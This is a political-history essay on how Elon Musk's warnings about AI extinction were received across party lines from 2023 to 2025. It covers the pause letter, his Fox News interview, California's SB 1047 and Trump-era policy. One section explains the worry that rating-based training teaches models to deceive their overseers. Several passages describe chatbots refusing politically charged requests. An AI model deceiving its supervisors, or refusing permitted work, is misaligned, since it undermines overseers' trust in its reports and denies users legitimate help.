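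Critics objected that Musk had funded FLI, the organisation that published the letter. Reuters, relying on the EU's lobbying register, described the Musk Foundation as FLI's main funder. That was fair about FLI's early years but misleading by 2023, after Buterin's much larger gift. Musk's donations might explain how FLI was able to contact him, but they don't explain why Bengio signed. FLI could have defused the criticism by disclosing the donations prominently, but it didn't discuss them in its published answers to critics.

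The remaining charge was about the letter's content. Its first footnote cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four objected that the letter made the companies look better by exaggerating what their products could do, and distracted from harm that was already happening, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of biased and false material.

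FLI answered the charge of hype by saying that AI systems were already competitive with people at a wide range of tasks and that nobody knew of a natural barrier to further progress. It gave the example of researchers who had repurposed a drug-discovery model to design chemical weapons. It also denied that anyone had to choose between addressing present harms and future risks, and pointed to its work on the EU's AI law and on American rules about misleading AI claims. The three years since have settled the argument about hype in FLI's favour. The argument about priorities is harder to settle, because people can care about both problems but have limited attention and political time to give them.

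That last dispute had political implications, which neither side discussed much. Fighting discrimination and bias was a cause of the left, so a Democrat who followed the dispute could conclude that serious, progressive critics worried about AI's present harms rather than the extinction risk Elon Musk warned about. That would have given her a reason to discount the extinction warning even if she had no strong feelings about Musk. If Democrats later cooled toward the warning, Gebru and Bender might be part of the reason, along with Musk.

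### The warning on Fox News

On 17 and 18 April 2023, less than three weeks after news of the letter broke, Fox News broadcast a two-part interview with Musk by Tucker Carlson, then its most popular host. Musk repeated his earlier warnings in much of the interview. He said AI was more dangerous than badly managed aircraft design or car production because it had the potential for "civilizational destruction", a possibility he called perhaps small but not trivial. Carlson asked whether AI could take control and reach a point where nobody could turn it off. Musk replied, "Yeah, absolutely," and the Daily Caller News Foundation used the exchange for its headline, *Elon Musk Tells Tucker Carlson AI Could 'Absolutely' Take Control Of Civilization*. Musk also argued again for early regulation, as he had to the governors in 2017.

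Musk now also complained about liberals. He said ChatGPT's makers were training it to be politically correct, which he saw as training it to lie, and that he would build an alternative called TruthGPT. In the second instalment of the interview, he predicted that AI would have a "significant influence" on elections (Halon, 2023, *Elon Musk warns of AI's impact on elections, calls for US oversight*). Elsewhere in the interview, he accused Mark Zuckerberg of spending $400 million on voter turnout as a cover for helping Democrats (UnHerd, 2023).

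Carlson took the political part of Musk's warning further than Musk had. Promoting the interview on another Fox programme, he agreed that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. But he said "the deeper problem" was that AI would control people's understanding of reality and could lie to them for political effect, apparently to help Democrats. Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson* described ChatGPT as the work of progressive programmers.

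Conservative viewers had already been sharing examples of ChatGPT refusing to argue one side of disputes about climate change or gender identity. The Washington Times (2023) reported that in one viral example, the chatbot would not utter a racial slur even to prevent a nuclear catastrophe. The complaint of political bias had a basis, since researchers who gave ChatGPT political questionnaires in early 2023 mostly found that its answers leaned left.

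Other right-wing outlets emphasized the extinction warning. The Daily Wire's *Elon Musk Warns Of Grave Danger That AI Could Pose To Humanity* opened with the need to regulate AI before it destroyed humanity, an argument for government intervention that its readers didn't often see there. The interview brought the warning to a large conservative audience in a friendly setting, a necessary first step if Musk's followers were to adopt it. Nobody polled viewers before and after, so what they remembered is unknown.

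### Why a lying model might be dangerous

Musk had linked bias to extinction before. "The danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly," he tweeted in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out. He rarely spelled out the argument, which is roughly as follows. Companies finish a chatbot by having people rate its answers and training it to give more of the kind they like. If the raters prefer a comfortable falsehood to an offensive truth, the system learns to tell people what they want to hear. That is a nuisance in a chatbot, but if a system were much cleverer than its makers, people would depend on its honest answers to find out what it was doing, and by then they would have trained it to be dishonest. Musk later illustrated the idea with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills its crew after mission control orders it to deceive them.

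Musk's argument about "woke AI" contains a serious idea. AI safety researchers worry a good deal about systems that mislead their supervisors and about training methods that reward pleasing answers over true ones. A left-wing researcher could accept the argument if the word "woke" were removed.

The argument gets weaker when Musk applies it. Most of the examples that annoyed conservatives were refusals, and declining to answer isn't lying. Someone also has to decide what counts as true on disputed questions, and a model trained to match Musk's opinions would be just as well trained to please its owner. Honesty also doesn't make a system safe, since it could tell the truth about harmful plans and still carry them out.

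His proposed remedy, an AI that cares about understanding the universe, has a worse problem. Such an AI would seek unlimited energy and computers, and might find a small sample of humans interesting enough. Musk told Carlson that it would be unlikely to wipe people out "because we are an interesting part of the universe," but Bostrom's warning about goals that only look harmless, in the book Musk had recommended in 2014, applies to curiosity as well.

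### A second meaning for "AI safety"

Before ChatGPT, "AI safety" had mainly meant preventing AI from killing people or helping someone else to do it. Afterward, it also covered the guardrails that companies added to stop their products producing hate speech and misinformation. Many conservatives saw those guardrails as censorship. Musk gave them an argument that removing the guardrails would be safer, because a model free to say offensive truths would not learn to deceive. In 2024, Axios credited him with leading the effort to rebrand AI safety in this sense, and quoted him telling a conference that AI should not learn to say untrue things, "even if those things are politically incorrect".

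Musk's two warnings about AI call for different policies. Someone afraid of losing control of AI will want outside tests, limits on the largest models and a regulator with the power to say no. Someone afraid of woke AI will want companies to stop interfering with what chatbots say, and may suspect that a regulator staffed by Democrats would increase the interference. Musk saw no conflict between the two views, since he wanted a regulator for catastrophic risks and fewer restrictions on speech, but his listeners could easily adopt only one. A Republican who learned from Musk that AI was dangerous might then have opposed the kind of agency Musk had been requesting since 2014.

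To an attentive Democrat, the combination made the warning sound partisan, which it had not when Musk spoke to the governors. She heard his argument about lying on Tucker Carlson's programme, with the word "woke" in it, just after he had told the country to elect Republicans. If any single moment made the warning sound right-wing, this is a good candidate. However, Axios was describing a struggle among technology executives and commentators, and no survey from 2023 shows how many voters on either side had noticed it. YouGov found that Democrats had warmed to Musk by May, which suggests that few of them were outraged.

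### The Senate forum and Bletchley Park

Politicians continued to treat Musk as an authority. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, invited him to a closed forum on AI on 13 September 2023, ten months after Musk had urged voters to elect a Republican Congress. Two Republican senators, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, helped organise it. The more than 20 guests included Altman, Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, along with union leaders and civil rights advocates. Schumer asked whether the government should have a role in overseeing AI, and every guest raised a hand.

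Speaking without notes, Musk called AI a double-edged sword that could do great good but also put civilisation at risk, according to a person in the room whose account was relayed in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023). He described future data centres large enough to be visible from space, and said he had raised the danger of superintelligence with senior officials in China. He also told the senators not to worry about self-driving cars. Tesla was selling driver-assistance software at the time. In an Echelon poll the previous year, 58% of voters favoured more regulation of driverless cars, the highest share for any of the nine items listed, which included abortion and large technology companies.

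The senators who objected to the forum did so because of rich technology executives in general, not Musk's politics. Josh Hawley, a Republican, stayed away and complained that Congress was asking monopolists for advice in private. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, also criticized holding the forum in private. Their objections crossed party lines, as the fight over state AI laws would two years later.

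Seven weeks after the forum, Musk attended the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, as a guest of the British government. He told a reporter that AI was one of the biggest threats to humanity and that it wasn't clear people could control something far cleverer than themselves. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration promising to cooperate on the risks. The next evening Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, interviewed Musk on stage in London. British commentators mocked Sunak for his deferential questions. Musk praised him for inviting China and said governments should act as a referee.

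Biden's administration sent Vice President Kamala Harris. On the summit's first day, she argued in a London speech that when a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his health plan, the harm is existential for him. She was widening the subject to include the harms that Gebru and Bender had accused FLI of neglecting, but she didn't dismiss the larger dangers, and Biden had signed his executive order two days earlier. If climate change is a guide, an issue becomes partisan when the leaders of the two parties publicly take opposite sides. In 2023 they hadn't done so on AI extinction risk. Although Democrats disliked Musk, their leaders hadn't told them to reject his warnings.

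Relations between Musk and the White House were also deteriorating for reasons other than AI. On 15 November, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Musk endorsed a post on X that accused Jewish communities of promoting hatred of white people. The White House condemned him for spreading antisemitic and racist hate, in a statement that did not mention AI.

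## 2024: support for SB 1047 and for Trump

On 13 July 2024 Musk endorsed Donald Trump, who had promised to repeal the main federal rules on AI safety. But six weeks later he backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures from developers of the largest AI models. The bill's supporters wanted a state law partly because they feared that Trump would win and repeal the federal rules.

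### The endorsement and the money

Musk endorsed Trump after a gunman injured Trump and killed a spectator at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. He then funded a large part of the effort to elect Trump. Between July and September he gave $75 million to America PAC, a political fund that can accept donations of any size, and Fortune (2024) reported that he was its only donor in those months. The fund worked mainly to get Trump's supporters in swing states to vote.

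Later filings showed much more spending. The Daily Herald reported that Musk put $232 million into supporting Trump and other Republicans before election day, and gave America PAC nearly $45 million in the three weeks starting on election day, some of it probably for earlier bills. The $232 million includes $20.5 million for a group that told voters Trump would refuse to sign a national abortion ban. *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election*, by Wright and Leeds-Matthews, gives the total after the year-end filings. That total is more than twenty times his publicly recorded gifts to FLI.

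AI safety played little part in Trump's campaign. The Republican platform did call Joe Biden's executive order on AI "dangerous" and accuse it of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" (Goldman, 2024, *Think Donald Trump's AI policy plans are predictable?*). Musk had also complained about left-wing bias in chatbots. But Biden's order had also led to the AI Safety Institute, a federal body meant to evaluate the most advanced models for dangers to the public. Musk had asked the governors for something similar in 2017, when he said that government should start by learning what the companies were doing.

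Trump had once called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", according to Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024). But in June 2024 he said on a podcast that the United States had to take the lead over China in AI.

### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. He told Semafor that the country needed a law because a president can cancel an earlier president's executive order. He added that Trump and his team couldn't care less about protecting the public from AI.

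The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered companies that trained such a model further, if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have set the computing thresholds, while the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation.

*Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) was meant to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would have been a serious crime. This last kind of harm came closest to Musk's warning, although the bill's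 opening findings mention weapons of mass destruction rather than extinction.

The bill required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety plan with trade secrets and other sensitive material removed. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. From 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. It had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and could not punish employees who told the authorities about dangers. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train such a model had to identify their customers.

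If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, the maximum penalties were about $10 million and $30 million.

Earlier drafts of SB 1047 were tougher. Wiener removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. He told KQED, in *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*, that he had made such changes largely to improve the bill's chances. He also dropped a threat of perjury charges and replaced a planned regulator with a board inside an existing agency. These were among the changes the AI company Anthropic had asked for, according to Government Technology's *California AI Bill Attracts Famous Critics, Supporters*.

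### A fight among Democrats

Prominent Democrats led the political opposition to a bill that a Democrat had written, and the AI industry split unevenly.

| | For SB 1047 | Against SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic politicians | Scott Wiener, most Democrats in the legislature | Members of Congress including Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna; San Francisco's mayor, London Breed; Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it |
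| Companies and investors | Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after the amendments | OpenAI, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, trade groups representing Google and Amazon |
| AI researchers | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio | Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li, Yann LeCun |
| Organisations | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which sponsored it; FLI | Chamber of Commerce, Silicon Valley Leadership Group |

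Opponents said the bill was vague and should have regulated harmful uses of models rather than the models themselves. They also predicted it would slow American companies in the race with China and leave AI in the hands of a few rich firms, Fortune (2024) reported. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) stressed its support for federal regulation. Pelosi called the bill "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed".

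The best objection concerned open models, which a developer publishes for anyone to download and change. Companies feared being liable for whatever strangers did with altered copies. Wiener's bill partly addressed this by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, and by making anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining a model at the required scale responsible as a developer. But the original company still had to take reasonable care that cheaper alterations would not make the model dangerous, and nobody knew how to guarantee that for an open model. Ng argued that companies would publish fewer models, so outside researchers would find fewer of their faults.

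Voters would have had trouble telling which party backed SB 1047 from the people on each side. Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill, as did Marc Andreessen, one of the investors advising Trump. Musk, Trump's biggest donor, supported it along with Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat and gay rights advocate who introduced it.

### The "tough call"

Musk announced his position in a post on X on 26 August, two days before the State Assembly voted. He called the decision "a tough call" that would upset some people, but said that, all things considered, California "should probably pass" the bill. He added that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, though his public warnings had begun only ten years earlier.

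Fortune (2024) wrote that Musk had "unexpectedly" voiced support for the bill, and mentioned him alongside Anthropic as one of the major names backing it. His support was less surprising given that xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, also ran the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm was one of the bill's sponsors. In June, a month before Musk endorsed Trump, Hendrycks had told Semafor that if Trump took a strong stance against AI safety, it might make sense not to ally with him.

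Wiener accepted Musk's support. He told KQED that he and Musk were not fans of each other but had common ground on this, and that the position fitted Musk's long record. But he didn't advertise the support. His office's press release *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, issued two days after Musk's post, quotes Hinton at length and mentions Bengio but not Musk. The office's later releases, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* and *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, also leave Musk out. Wiener needed the votes of Democratic legislators and then a Democratic governor's signature, and quoting Trump's largest donor in an election year was a poor way to win them over.

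The bill's leading opponents rarely used Musk in their arguments either. Breed came out against the bill on the day Musk endorsed it, complaining in her letter of unnecessary bureaucracy. Three days later, Pelosi attacked the bill's content on the radio.

There is little sign that Musk changed any votes. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 to 1 in May. After his post, the Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16 and the Senate approved the final version by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Opposition in the Senate grew, although the industry's summer-long campaign is a likelier cause than Musk. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) records that two Republicans, Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, abstained when a Senate committee voted in May. They had not committed themselves then, so they were good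 candidates for Musk to persuade, but both voted no in August. Two Republicans in the Assembly, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voted yes, though they may well have done so without his support for the bill.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. According to Wiener, Newsom objected in his veto message both that the bill went too far and that it didn't go far enough. Within about a day, Musk called Wiener "an utter scumbag" on X in a quarrel about a San Francisco street fair and Wiener's other legislation. Grimes (2024), in *Elon Musk on California’s Flagrant Sen. Scott Wiener*, quoted the insult approvingly and did not mention that the two men had just been on the same side.

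Newsom set up a working group on AI when he vetoed the bill. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* credits the group's work with helping to prepare SB 53, a milder bill from Wiener. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

### What voters thought of the bill

Democratic voters in California supported SB 1047 more than Republican voters did. In July 2024, 66% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans wanted Newsom to sign the bill if it passed, according to the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI 2024), a think tank that favours regulation. When AIPI asked how their state legislators should vote, 39% of Republicans said for the bill, 25% said against and 36% weren't sure. A trusted Republican messenger might have had some effect on those who weren't sure.

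Pollsters tend to find support for policies they favour, so the wording of their questions matters. AIPI wrote one question with an economist who opposed the bill, and it gave the arguments of both sides. Voters still supported the bill by 62% to 25%, with 68% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans in favour, as AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported. The polling firm Bold Decision (2024), in a memo unfavourable to the bill, found that 51% of likely voters thought the federal government was the best place to set AI policy, while 25% preferred the states. Voters could easily have held both opinions, wanting rules but preferring that the federal government write them.

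None of this shows that Musk changed anyone's opinion. Before he said anything, support had already risen from 59% in AIPI's *New Poll* to 65% in its *Poll*. Opposition had risen by almost as much, which suggests that fewer people were undecided or that the question had changed. After his post, a YouGov survey found that 80% of registered voters nationwide wanted Newsom to sign the bill. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) compares that with the 77% support another firm had found in California earlier in the year. The two surveys covered different populations, and a three-point difference would mean little anyway.

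These polls suggest that, at least on this bill, fear of AI had not become associated with the right by the time Musk joined Trump. Democratic voters were the most supportive of regulating dangerous AI, even though Pelosi and other well-known Democrats had told them the bill was the wrong way to do it. A state bill is an imperfect test, because Republicans tend to dislike regulation of any kind, and a Californian could support SB 1047 out of worry about cyberattacks without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

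### Did the post cost him anything?

Musk's support for SB 1047 was to some extent a costly signal, an act that would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean it. xAI was building models large enough to come under the bill. *Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California’s AI bill* (2024) pointed out that moving out of California, as Musk had pledged to do, would not have exempted the company. He also took the opposite side from OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen, when most people in his position kept quiet or lobbied against the bill.

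It is hard to see much commercial advantage for Musk in supporting the bill, though the cynical explanation is that he wanted to burden his competitors. He was feuding with OpenAI, and xAI had enough money to benefit if opponents were right that the bill would favour rich companies. But the bill would have put the same duties on xAI as on OpenAI, and a company barely a year old would probably have found them harder to meet than an established one. xAI had also published a model for others to download, so the rules on altered copies were as much a problem for Musk as for Meta. The start-ups that a rich company might want to crush were mostly too small for the bill to regulate directly.

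Musk still risked little by supporting SB 1047. Wiener described the bill as writing into law what the largest companies had already promised to do, so a company that meant to keep its promises stood to lose little. Many of the people Semafor spoke to in June doubted that the bill would become law. Posting his support cost Musk no money, while in the same quarter he gave America PAC $75 million, several times the largest penalty xAI would have faced for a first violation on a model that cost $100 million to train.

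Musk's support for SB 1047 was probably sincere. His post is better evidence of this than his signature on the pause letter, which would not have hurt xAI. But he supported the bill in only one sentence, qualified with "probably", and gave far more to Trump, who had promised to cancel the federal AI rules. Judging by his spending, AI safety was not near the top of his priorities.

### Hopes for a friend at court

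Some safety advocates were more hopeful and thought Musk's support for Trump had given him a chance to change Trump's mind. Three days after the election, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group run by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, launched a petition asking Trump to make Musk his special adviser on AI. The group hoped for 10,000 signatures. One of its analysts, David Robusto, cited the founding of OpenAI, the pause letter and SB 1047 as signs that Musk was deeply committed to safety. *The push for Elon Musk to lead American AI policy* (Feiner, 2024) reported that Robusto also had a more modest hope. Musk was about to lead a drive to cut the federal government, and he might at least spare the agencies that worked on AI safety.

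Robusto admitted that Musk had said little about which policies he wanted, apart from a dedicated safety agency. He welcomed this because it suggested that Musk was still open to persuasion. It could equally have meant that Musk had not thought much about the details, despite having warned about AI for ten years.

At a technology conference in Lisbon, Max Tegmark, the head of FLI, also said he hoped Musk's views could shape Trump's approach (Nextgov, *What Trump 2.0 means for tech and AI regulation*, 2024). He told Davies (*Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*, 2024) that Musk had "put his money where his mouth was" on SB 1047. He thought much depended on whether Trump listened to Musk or to the Republican Party's instinct against all regulation. He wasn't very worried about losing Biden's order, because he considered it weak.

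People with less at stake also thought it possible. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, imagined Trump asking Musk whom to put in charge of the AI Safety Institute. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson argued in a piece carried by the Anchorage Daily News (2024) that Musk would put ideology and ego before his financial interests. Her example was Twitter, which lost much of its value under him but brought him influence with Republicans.

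Axios' *Musk is AI policy's giant question mark* (2024) described two sides of Musk, one afraid of runaway AI and the other opposed to "woke" AI, and asked which would influence Trump. Its example was the Department of Energy's work with Anthropic to check that the company's models would not help people build nuclear weapons. Musk had warned about this kind of danger. But the fix is to train a model to refuse certain requests, which closely resembles what Musk and his allies called censorship, and such testing was being done under the order that Trump had promised to revoke.

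Musk also had a conflict of interest. As Trump's AI adviser, he would have helped write the rules for xAI and its competitors. The petition said that "proper mechanisms" could deal with this, which is hard to believe given that he owned one of the companies. He had rivals for Trump's attention too. Goldman listed Andreessen, the investors David Sacks and Shaun Maguire, and Jacob Helberg among the others who might advise the president-elect on AI. Axios warned that Trump's favour rarely lasted and that Musk might already be overreaching.

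Advocates who publicly made Musk their champion also put the cause at risk, because they gave Democrats a reason to see AI safety as his project when he was more closely identified with Trump than almost anyone outside Trump's family. But the possible benefit was large, because Republicans were about to control the White House and Congress. In polling by AIPI, 76% of Republicans said they preferred Musk's views on AI policy to Andreessen's, and 81% wanted Musk to spend significant time on the subject. The first question compared one of the most famous men in the world with an investor many voters had probably never heard of, so the answers reflect Musk's popularity more than views on regulation. Still, the polling suggests that Republicans would have listened to him.

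Musk had not asked for one by the time Trump took office. The newsletter Transformer, which had wanted him to use his influence, reported that he did not appear to have posted about AI policy since the election.

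## 2025: Musk in the Trump administration and rival conservative voices

At the start of 2025, Musk probably had better access to a president than anyone else who feared AI extinction had ever had. He gave news conferences in the Oval Office and had access to almost every federal department (Billot, 2025). Max Tegmark and others had hoped he would use this access to argue for AI safety, but there is little public sign that he did.

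### Who got the AI jobs

Trump put Musk in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a temporary team that cut federal staff and spending, but gave AI policy to other people. David Sacks, an investor and old friend of Musk's, became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sriram Krishnan, until recently a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, joined as an AI policy adviser. Michael Kratsios, who had close links to the investor Peter Thiel, returned to run the White House science office. Transformer called this close to the worst case for AI safety.

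Musk had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 10–20%. Transformer argued that, by his own estimate, nothing else he was doing mattered as much, and urged him to take over the AI part of Sacks's job. Because he seemed to have plenty of influence, it thought other projects had distracted him. He may instead have argued for safety in private and lost, but nobody involved appears to have described such an argument.

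Musk's interventions on AI that year usually targeted a competitor. In January Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, and within a day Musk posted that the companies didn't have the money. In May he reportedly tried to hold up an OpenAI project in Abu Dhabi unless xAI could join it. Since he was willing to contradict Trump's announcements publicly, fear of offending Trump can't fully explain why he kept quiet about AI safety.

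A June opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *What next for artificial intelligence after the Trump-Musk blowup*, gave Musk a larger, indirect role. It credited his endorsement and money with bringing a group of technologists into government, including Sacks and Krishnan, who took apart Biden's AI policies within five months. Although Trump owed Musk a great deal, Sacks and Krishnan had other ways into government. Sacks had hosted a fundraiser for Trump a month before Musk endorsed him, and Krishnan came from Andreessen's firm. The article also listed blocking state AI laws among the group's achievements, but the Senate voted against blocking them weeks later.

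### What the administration did about AI

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Musk's documented part |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump revoked Biden's AI order | None known; Trump had promised this before Musk endorsed him |
| 11 February | Vice President JD Vance played down AI safety at a summit in Paris | None known |
| February and March | DOGE's layoffs threatened the AI Safety Institute, which survived | Musk led DOGE in practice, but nothing shows that he singled out the institute or saved it |
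| 3 June | The Commerce Department took "safety" out of the institute's name | None known; he had left the government days earlier |
| 23 July | The White House published its AI action plan | None known |
| 23 July | Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in government | Sacks and Krishnan designed it, but Musk had helped spread the complaint behind it |

Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The AI Safety Institute's staff were not invited, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025), and soon afterwards Britain dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. The Paris summit was part of a series that began at Bletchley Park, where Musk was a guest. He did not publicly object to Vance's speech.

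The institute had outlasted Biden's order, but a week after the summit, reporters learned that the administration was preparing to fire up to 500 people at the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST employed about 3,400 people, Fortune (2025) reported. DOGE was targeting probationary employees across the government. These are recent hires with less job protection, and they made up most of the institute's staff because it was so new. Axios said it was unclear whether the administration disliked the institute's work or just found its staff easy to fire.

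The cuts were much smaller. In early March NIST fired 73 people, none of them technical staff, including 42 who worked in the offices that support American chip manufacturing, Axios (2025) found. *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (Axios, 2025) attributed the institute's survival to pushback from Congress, support from technology companies and the expertise of its staff. It also reported that xAI had signed an agreement under Biden to work with the institute on testing. Unlike similar deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, this one had never been public, and it was unclear whether xAI had let the institute test Grok. Some former officials saw the agreement as a good sign for the institute.

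Americans for Responsible Innovation had hoped that Musk would at least spare the agencies working on AI safety. The institute survived, but the evidence indicates that other people saved it, and Musk's own cost-cutting team had frightened its staff.

In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) says he acted under Trump's direction. Lutnick complained that officials had long used national security as an excuse for "censorship and regulations", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. He treated safety and censorship as the same problem, as Musk and his allies had done since 2022. But the idea need not have come from Musk, because members of Congress from both parties had already backed a bill to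 rename the institute.

The July action plan contained more than 90 federal policies meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. The White House adviser Dean Ball was its main drafter, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. The plan favoured building AI quickly with little regulation, but it also called for the government to test the most capable models for national security risks and to support research on controlling AI.

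### The order against "woke AI"

Musk's influence is clearest in the order that Trump signed the same day. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), told agencies to buy only language models that are politically neutral and "truth-seeking", meaning that they answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. A company can show neutrality by disclosing the instructions it gives its model. If it breaks the rules and doesn't fix the problem, it may have to pay for the removal of its system. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) pointed out that the government is the technology industry's biggest buyer, so companies had a reason to comply.

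One of Trump's examples was a model that would not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Google's Gemini had given that answer in 2024, and Musk had shown it to his followers and called it "extremely alarming". The Daily Dot then found that Grok gave the same answer. *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2025) named Musk among those who had taken up the complaint about woke AI. Musk, too, had used the term "truth-seeking", for the AI he promised Tucker Carlson.

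Musk had argued that an AI trained to lie could become deadly. Trump's order repeated the complaint about lying but omitted the danger to human life. The only "existential threat" it mentions is one that diversity programmes supposedly pose to reliable AI. The order made federal policy of half of Musk's message, the half that required least of AI companies. It was also good for xAI, which marketed Grok as the alternative to politically correct chatbots. Nine days before the order, the Pentagon had announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, less than a week after Grok praised Hitler on X.

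### The break with Trump

By then Musk and Trump had fallen out. Musk's political value had already slipped in April, when a candidate he had spent $21 million to support lost a Wisconsin court election. New Lines Magazine's *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism* blamed the defeat partly on Musk's unpopularity. Musk left the government at the end of May. On 5 June he and Trump attacked each other in public, and Musk endorsed a call for Trump's impeachment. They were fighting over Trump's tax and spending bill, not AI, and Musk thought the bill would add far too much to the national debt. In OPB's *No ‘going back’ for Elon Musk after calling for Trump impeachment* (2025), Bannon traced the friction to Trump's refusal to let Musk stay longer in his job.

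The break is a rough test of how much Musk had influenced AI policy. The Washington Examiner article predicted that his exit would unsettle the administration's light-touch approach, but seven weeks later the White House published an action plan that continued it. If Musk had been the main force behind deregulation, or had been quietly holding it back, policy should have changed after he left, but it is hard to find any change.

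Musk and Trump gradually reconciled. In September they shook hands at the memorial for Charlie Kirk, a murdered conservative activist, and in November Musk attended a White House dinner for the Saudi crown prince. *Elon Musk*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, reports an allegation that Musk was one of several technology leaders who persuaded Trump in 2026 to replace an order regulating the most capable AI models with a weaker one. If that is true, the clearest reported case of Musk influencing Trump on AI safety led to less regulation.

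### The Senate vote on state AI laws

The bill Musk was attacking also contained a moratorium on state AI laws, which the House had approved as a ten-year ban. Under the Senate's version, states that enforced their own AI rules would have lost access to a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Particle's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Restore State Authority Over AI Regulation*. Sacks and Kratsios supported the moratorium, and Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described it as the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta.

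Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, first agreed with Ted Cruz, who had floated the moratorium, to cut it to five years and exempt laws on children's safety and artists' likenesses. She soon abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins in proposing to remove the moratorium. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) reports that the Senate voted to do so at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted no. Senators were less united than the margin suggests, because even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once the compromise had collapsed.

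On the Senate floor, Blackburn praised the states for protecting children online and entertainers whose voices and faces AI can copy, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. Her argument had little to do with extinction. Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the whole bill in the House but later opposed the moratorium, objecting that it "is not what President Trump ran on". Republicans were willing to defy the tech right over AI, but they didn't have to believe Musk's warning to do so.

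Musk had reasons both to support and to oppose the moratorium on state AI laws. xAI stood to gain from it, but he had backed a state law in California. He repeatedly attacked the bill's cost around the time of the vote but does not appear to have taken a public position on the moratorium, and his silence is not evidence that he supported or opposed it.

### Bannon turns the demon on Musk

Steve Bannon's feud with Musk began in late 2024 over H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers. Musk defended the visas and promised to "go to war" over them, and Bannon called him "evil", according to OPB's *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (2025). In January, Bannon vowed to curb Musk's influence over the new administration, as Confino's *Steve Bannon vows to demolish Elon Musk’s political influence* (2025) reported.

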